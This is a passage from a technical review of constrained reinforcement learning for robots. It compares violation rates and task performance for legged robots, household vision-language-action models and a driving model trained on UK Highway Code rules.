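Using penalties with this method can also encourage a robot to break rules. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step for its task and loses 2 for using a lot of power, for a total of −1. Breaking a hard rule multiplies that total by zero, so the robot gains by breaking it. The researchers avoid this by making every reward positive, for example by rewarding low power use instead of penalizing high use. Their claim that any penalty creates an incentive to break rules seems too strong, because ending the episode benefits the robot only if the reward still to come is negative. But even when that reward is positive, a penalty reduces how much the robot loses by breaking a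 rule.

### Over the speed limit for 11.58% of the time

To measure the effect of the soft rules, the researchers trained three more policies, one without any soft rules and two that each lacked one rule. They ran each policy on 5,000 simulated robots on easy rocky ground. The table shows the percentage of time that each policy spent breaking each rule.

| Rule | All rules | No soft rules | No speed rule | No posture rule |
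|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking speed | 11.58 | 22.66 | 21.79 | 12.78 |
| Leg posture | 6.45 | 38.60 | 7.94 | 52.91 |
| Foot slip | 2.52 | 4.27 | 2.53 | 2.75 |
| Knee torque | 0.006 | 13.92 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Joint speed | 0 | 4.89 | 0 | 0 |
| Stumbling | 0 | 3.42 | 0 | 0 |

The rules on knee torque, joint speed and stumbling nearly eliminated the violations they covered. The speed rule only halved the time spent over the limit. Hip torque hardly ever exceeded its limit under any policy, so the hip torque rule made no visible difference. Removing one rule mostly affected the behaviour it covered, which suggests a designer can change one limit without retuning the rest.

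Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues attribute the 11.58% to a conflict between the rule and the task. At 0.25 metres per second, a robot covers exactly 2.5 metres in ten seconds, so it can reach the furthest targets only by walking at the limit the whole time. A policy that never broke the rule would not reach them.

This can't be the whole explanation. The targets are spread evenly from 0.3 metres behind the robot to 2.5 metres ahead, so half of them are less than 1.1 metres ahead. The body can also stop 0.3 metres short, because the arm covers the rest. The robot therefore has more than enough time to reach most targets. But it gets reward for every step it spends on target, so arriving early increases the total even when the target is close, and a small excess brings only a small penalty. The researchers also acknowledge this second cause, calling some remaining violation an expected result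 of the method.

An earlier version of the study, *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2025), supports the idea that distance matters. It used the same speed limit and episode length, but the targets lay within 1.2 metres, and the robot spent 0.08% of the time over the limit. The reward, terrain and some of the other rules also differed, so we can't attribute the whole difference to distance.

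Violations increased moderately on steeper hills. Time over the speed limit rose from 11.66% on the easiest hills to 15.14% on the steepest, time in unusual postures from 5.22% to 8.16%, and slipping from 2.55% to 3.50%.

The policy with all the rules broke no hard rule in 5,000 episodes on easy rocky ground. With that many trials, the true rate of hard-rule violations could still be as high as about 6 episodes in 10,000. The hill results cover only the soft rules.

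On average, the gripper ended up 3.22 centimetres and 6.83 degrees from its target on easy terrain, and about 13 centimetres away in the steepest craters. The paper describes tracking without the soft rules as "broadly intact" but gives no figure, so it is unclear how much the soft rules reduce accuracy, if at all. The paper also reports how often the robot broke each limit but not by how much.

### Legged robots outside the simulator

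In *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026) ran a related method, DeCap, on a real humanoid, the Unitree G1. They wanted it to walk without jerky movements, which can unbalance it and wear out its parts. DeCap limits each joint's acceleration, speed and torque, and how fast its commands change. The limits are tight for the arms and loose for the legs, which have to react to uneven ground.

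DeCap also ends the stream of reward at random, but it can do so before the robot breaks a limit. The chance of ending it is 37.5% per step at 85% of an arm limit and 50% at the limit, and it rises towards 100% beyond the limit. In the lunar study, the chance is close to zero just past a soft limit. This may be one reason why violations were so much rarer with DeCap, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

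In simulation, the researchers measured the share of time steps in which at least one joint exceeded its limit on acceleration or command changes. The ranges below cover both limits for arms and legs. Return here measures only how well the robot followed the commanded walking velocity.

| Training | Steps over a limit | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Light penalty for jerky commands | 5.1–7.9% | 39.02 |
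| Stronger penalty | 0.15–0.31% | 36.02 |
| DeCap, acting from 70% of the limit | 0.10–0.16% | 35.00 |
| DeCap, acting from 90% of the limit | 0.16–0.19% | 37.20 |
| DeCap, acting from 50% of the limit | 0.82–4.02% | 27.45 |

This is one of the few direct measurements of how much return is lost by following the rules. Compared with the light penalty, the main version of DeCap gave up about 10% of the return and nearly eliminated the violations. The version that acts from 90% gave up only 5% and had slightly more violations. That looks like the better trade-off, though Panchal and colleagues kept the 70% version as the main one. An early warning can do harm, since training collapsed when DeCap acted from 50%.

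The stronger penalty did almost as well as DeCap, which weakens the case that explicit limits are necessary. A comparison with plain Constraints as Terminations is less fair because that policy's training applied the loose leg limits to the whole body and so did not enforce the tighter arm limits.

On the real robot, arm commands changed by an average of 0.10 radians per second with DeCap, compared with 0.25 with the stronger penalty. Average arm acceleration was 1.75 radians per second squared, compared with 3.82. The head, torso and wrist also shook less on carpet, grass, gravel and slopes. With a 1.2-kilogram weight on its right hand, the robot finished every DeCap run without help, while an operator had to step in during runs with the baseline. These results show differences in smoothness over a few trials, while the violation rates and returns come from the simulator.

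Researchers have also tested other legged robots outside simulation. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization*, tested a six-legged robot on snow-covered slopes and stairs. A model-based controller between the learned policy and the motors applies hard and soft rules, so engineers can add rules after training. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) trained a policy for the two-legged robot Bolt in simulation, limiting the probability of breaking each rule, then transferred it directly to the hardware.

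In these cases the learning took place in simulation. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) also trains a four-legged robot in the real world and aims to keep it within its limits throughout training. According to the paper, only two earlier robots had learned to walk outside a simulator. One had six legs and learned within 20 minutes without falling, while the other had four and needed a separate policy to get up after falls.

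### Robots that follow household instructions

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "find an apple", into robot commands. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, trained one with a violation budget and a Lagrange multiplier. Their simulated robot moves through homes, fetches objects, and incurs costs around hazards such as fragile items and dangerous equipment. They report that cumulative cost was 83.58% lower than with the best earlier method, and that the task success rate rose by 3.85%.

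Later methods use it as the baseline to improve on. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) replaces the budget with an estimate of the feasible set. The policy learns only from task reward in states estimated to be feasible, and learns only to become safer in all other states. A second vision-language model supplies the safety scores by grading each camera image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is. The table shows success rate and average cost per episode on four simulated tasks.

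| Task | No safety training | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home robot, navigate | 45% / 13.2 | 59% / 1.82 | 68% / 1.44 |
| Home robot, fetch an object | 15% / 14.1 | 34% / 8.98 | 49% / 5.50 |
| TurtleBot, navigate | 30% / 22.2 | 34% / 14.6 | 54% / 6.90 |
| Franka arm, reach past an obstacle | 10% / 45.0 | 34% / 13.4 | 45% / 3.50 |

As in the ACQL tests, an episode with a violation doesn't count as a success, so the success rates on the fetching task can't show whether safety training made the robots better or worse at the task itself. Safety training seems to triple the rate, but the policy without it may have fetched the object far more often than 15% of the time. The comparison between SafeVLA and ShieldVLA is fairer, since both started from the same model and had the same amount of training. The abstract gives an average reduction in cost of 57%, but the reductions in the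 paper's results, which include a fifth, simpler task, average about 47%.

When Tayal and Nambi replaced the graded safety scores with a simple record of collisions, the TurtleBot's cost fell from 6.90 to 2.80 and its success rate fell from 54% to 31%. They count this as a failure, but the resulting policy would be the better one if the aim were to minimize violations first.

Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, give a clear case of the same conflict. They describe a simulated robot that had to find an apple:

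- With its ordinary policy, it kept retrying a blocked move and failed, with a cost of 23.
- With a method that checked only the safety of the next action, it stopped early, with a cost of 3.
- With their method, VICS-G, it reached the apple, with a cost of 11.

VICS-G leaves the trained model unchanged. When the model's proposed action looks doubtful, VICS-G compares a few alternatives by how likely the model is to choose them, how safe they look, and whether they leave a way to finish the task. In six simulated settings, it cut average cost by between 1.9% and 57.5%, so the benefit was small in at least one setting. Success rates also matter, because a robot that gave up would do best on cost alone, and they stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the ordinary policy's. The comparison is a fair test of how much following safety rules reduces success, because the same model drives the robot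 in both cases and the researchers report success and cost separately.

Following a rule can even help with the task. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added a safety filter to existing models for robot arms, which improved obstacle avoidance by 59.16% and task success by 17.25%. Task success probably rose because an arm that hits an obstacle often fails at its task too. The blocked road is different because the rule there forbids the only quick way to the goal.

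*SafeDojo* (2026) uses a video model to predict the safety costs of a robot's planned actions, then trains the policy to keep those costs low. This should reduce the need for real collisions during training.

### A driving model trained on the Highway Code

Traffic rules are harder to put into numbers than joint limits. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, translated three parts of the UK Highway Code into logic:

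- **Rule 125, safe speed.** Road layout, other road users, weather and visibility each set a speed, and the car may not exceed the lowest.
- **Rule 126, following distance.** The software takes a normal stopping distance and multiplies it by the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, road surface and vehicle.
- **Rule H, road-user priority.** The car must slow down when, for example, a pedestrian is waiting to cross a road that it is turning into.

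The model receives a camera image, a navigation instruction, and readings such as the car's speed, and it outputs throttle and steering. It first learned to copy an automated driver in the CARLA simulator from about 20,000 images. In the second stage, it proposed four actions for each image. A simple motion model predicted where each action would take the car, and the software checked the result against the rules.

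Each action scored +1 for every applicable rule it kept and −1 for every one it broke, averaged over those rules, plus a small bonus for the share kept. The software then subtracted the squared difference between the action and the expert's action. So all three rules are soft and have equal weight.

Because of the averaging, yielding to a pedestrian is worth 2.05 points more than driving on when only Rule H applies, but only 0.68 more when the other two rules also apply. If the expert held full throttle in a scene where all three apply, and yielding required no throttle, the model would lose 1 point for differing from the expert and gain 0.68 for yielding, so driving on would earn the higher reward.

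Dagda and colleagues compared three training algorithms, and Dr. GRPO performed best. It doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, the step that made larger penalties ineffective in Dong and colleagues' experiments. On about 3,600 test images, the overall violation rate fell from 7.07% after copying to 2.41%. Each rule's score runs from −1, if the model always breaks the rule, to +1, if it always keeps it.

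| Rule | Score after copying | Score after rule training | Violation rate after rule training |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, priority | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0% |
| 125, speed | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.1% |
| 126, distance | 0.75 | 0.80 | 5.9% |

Before rule training, the model never slowed down when it had to give way, but afterwards it always did. The speed rule was already easy, except on roads labelled icy, where compliance rose from 43.6% to 100%. Some of this "ice" may have been rain, because the researchers collected data in clear and rainy weather and a vision-language model labelled the roads.

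Following distance hardly improved. The last column comes from a separate set of training runs. Its 5.9% is hard to reconcile with a score of 0.80, which would mean a violation about one time in ten, so the two figures probably use different sets of images.

### What removing each rule changed

The researchers retrained the model three times, each time leaving one rule out of the reward.

| Rule left out | Rule H violations | Rule 125 violations | Rule 126 violations |
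|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| H | 6.1% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| 125 | 5.4% | 0.2% | 5.7% |
| 126 | 4.4% | 0.1% | 8.0% |

Dagda and colleagues conclude that each rule mainly teaches the behaviour it describes. Their results support this for following distance but not for priority, because leaving out the speed rule raised failures to yield almost as much as leaving out the priority rule.

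Even the model that never received a reward for yielding failed to yield only 6.1% of the time, compared with 100% before the second stage. Most of the improvement on this rule must therefore have come from something other than that reward. It may have come from the penalty for differing from the expert, which gave the model 15 more rounds of practice at copying, or from the other two rules, which also reward slowing down. A run with the copying penalty and no rules would help to settle this, but the paper doesn't include one.

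The same gap affects the finding that rule training improved the driving. The average throttle error fell from 47% to 19% and the steering error from 19% to 5%, which the researchers take as evidence that compliance and performance don't conflict. But these errors measure how closely the model matched the expert, which the second stage trained it directly to do. They don't show whether the car would reach its destination or how long it would take. The best model braked in 38.7% of straight-road cases and accelerated in 4%, compared with about 30% and about 10% for the other two algorithms. It would probably drive more slowly, but nobody measured by how much, because the model never controlled a moving car, even in the simulator.

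The rule-checking software uses the same kind of scene description in training and testing. If the vision-language model fails to detect a pedestrian, the software doesn't apply Rule H or count a failure to yield to that pedestrian. A result of zero violations therefore covers only detected pedestrians.

### Deliberate and mistaken violations in traffic

On public roads, it can be hard to tell whether a car broke a rule on purpose. Crossing a double yellow line to pass a delivery truck, as in the Waymo incidents from the first section, can be a reasonable choice, like the golf cart's choice. In the San Francisco case, the car may have crossed the line on purpose, but the length of the crossing may have been a mistake.

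A bystander can't tell whether a car crossed a line deliberately or by mistake. An investigator would need to know what the car detected, which other routes its software evaluated, and how long the software predicted the car would be over the line. The press reports don't include that information or describe how Waymo's software weighs one rule against another, so they can't be used to judge how well penalties, budgets or ranked rules work in traffic.
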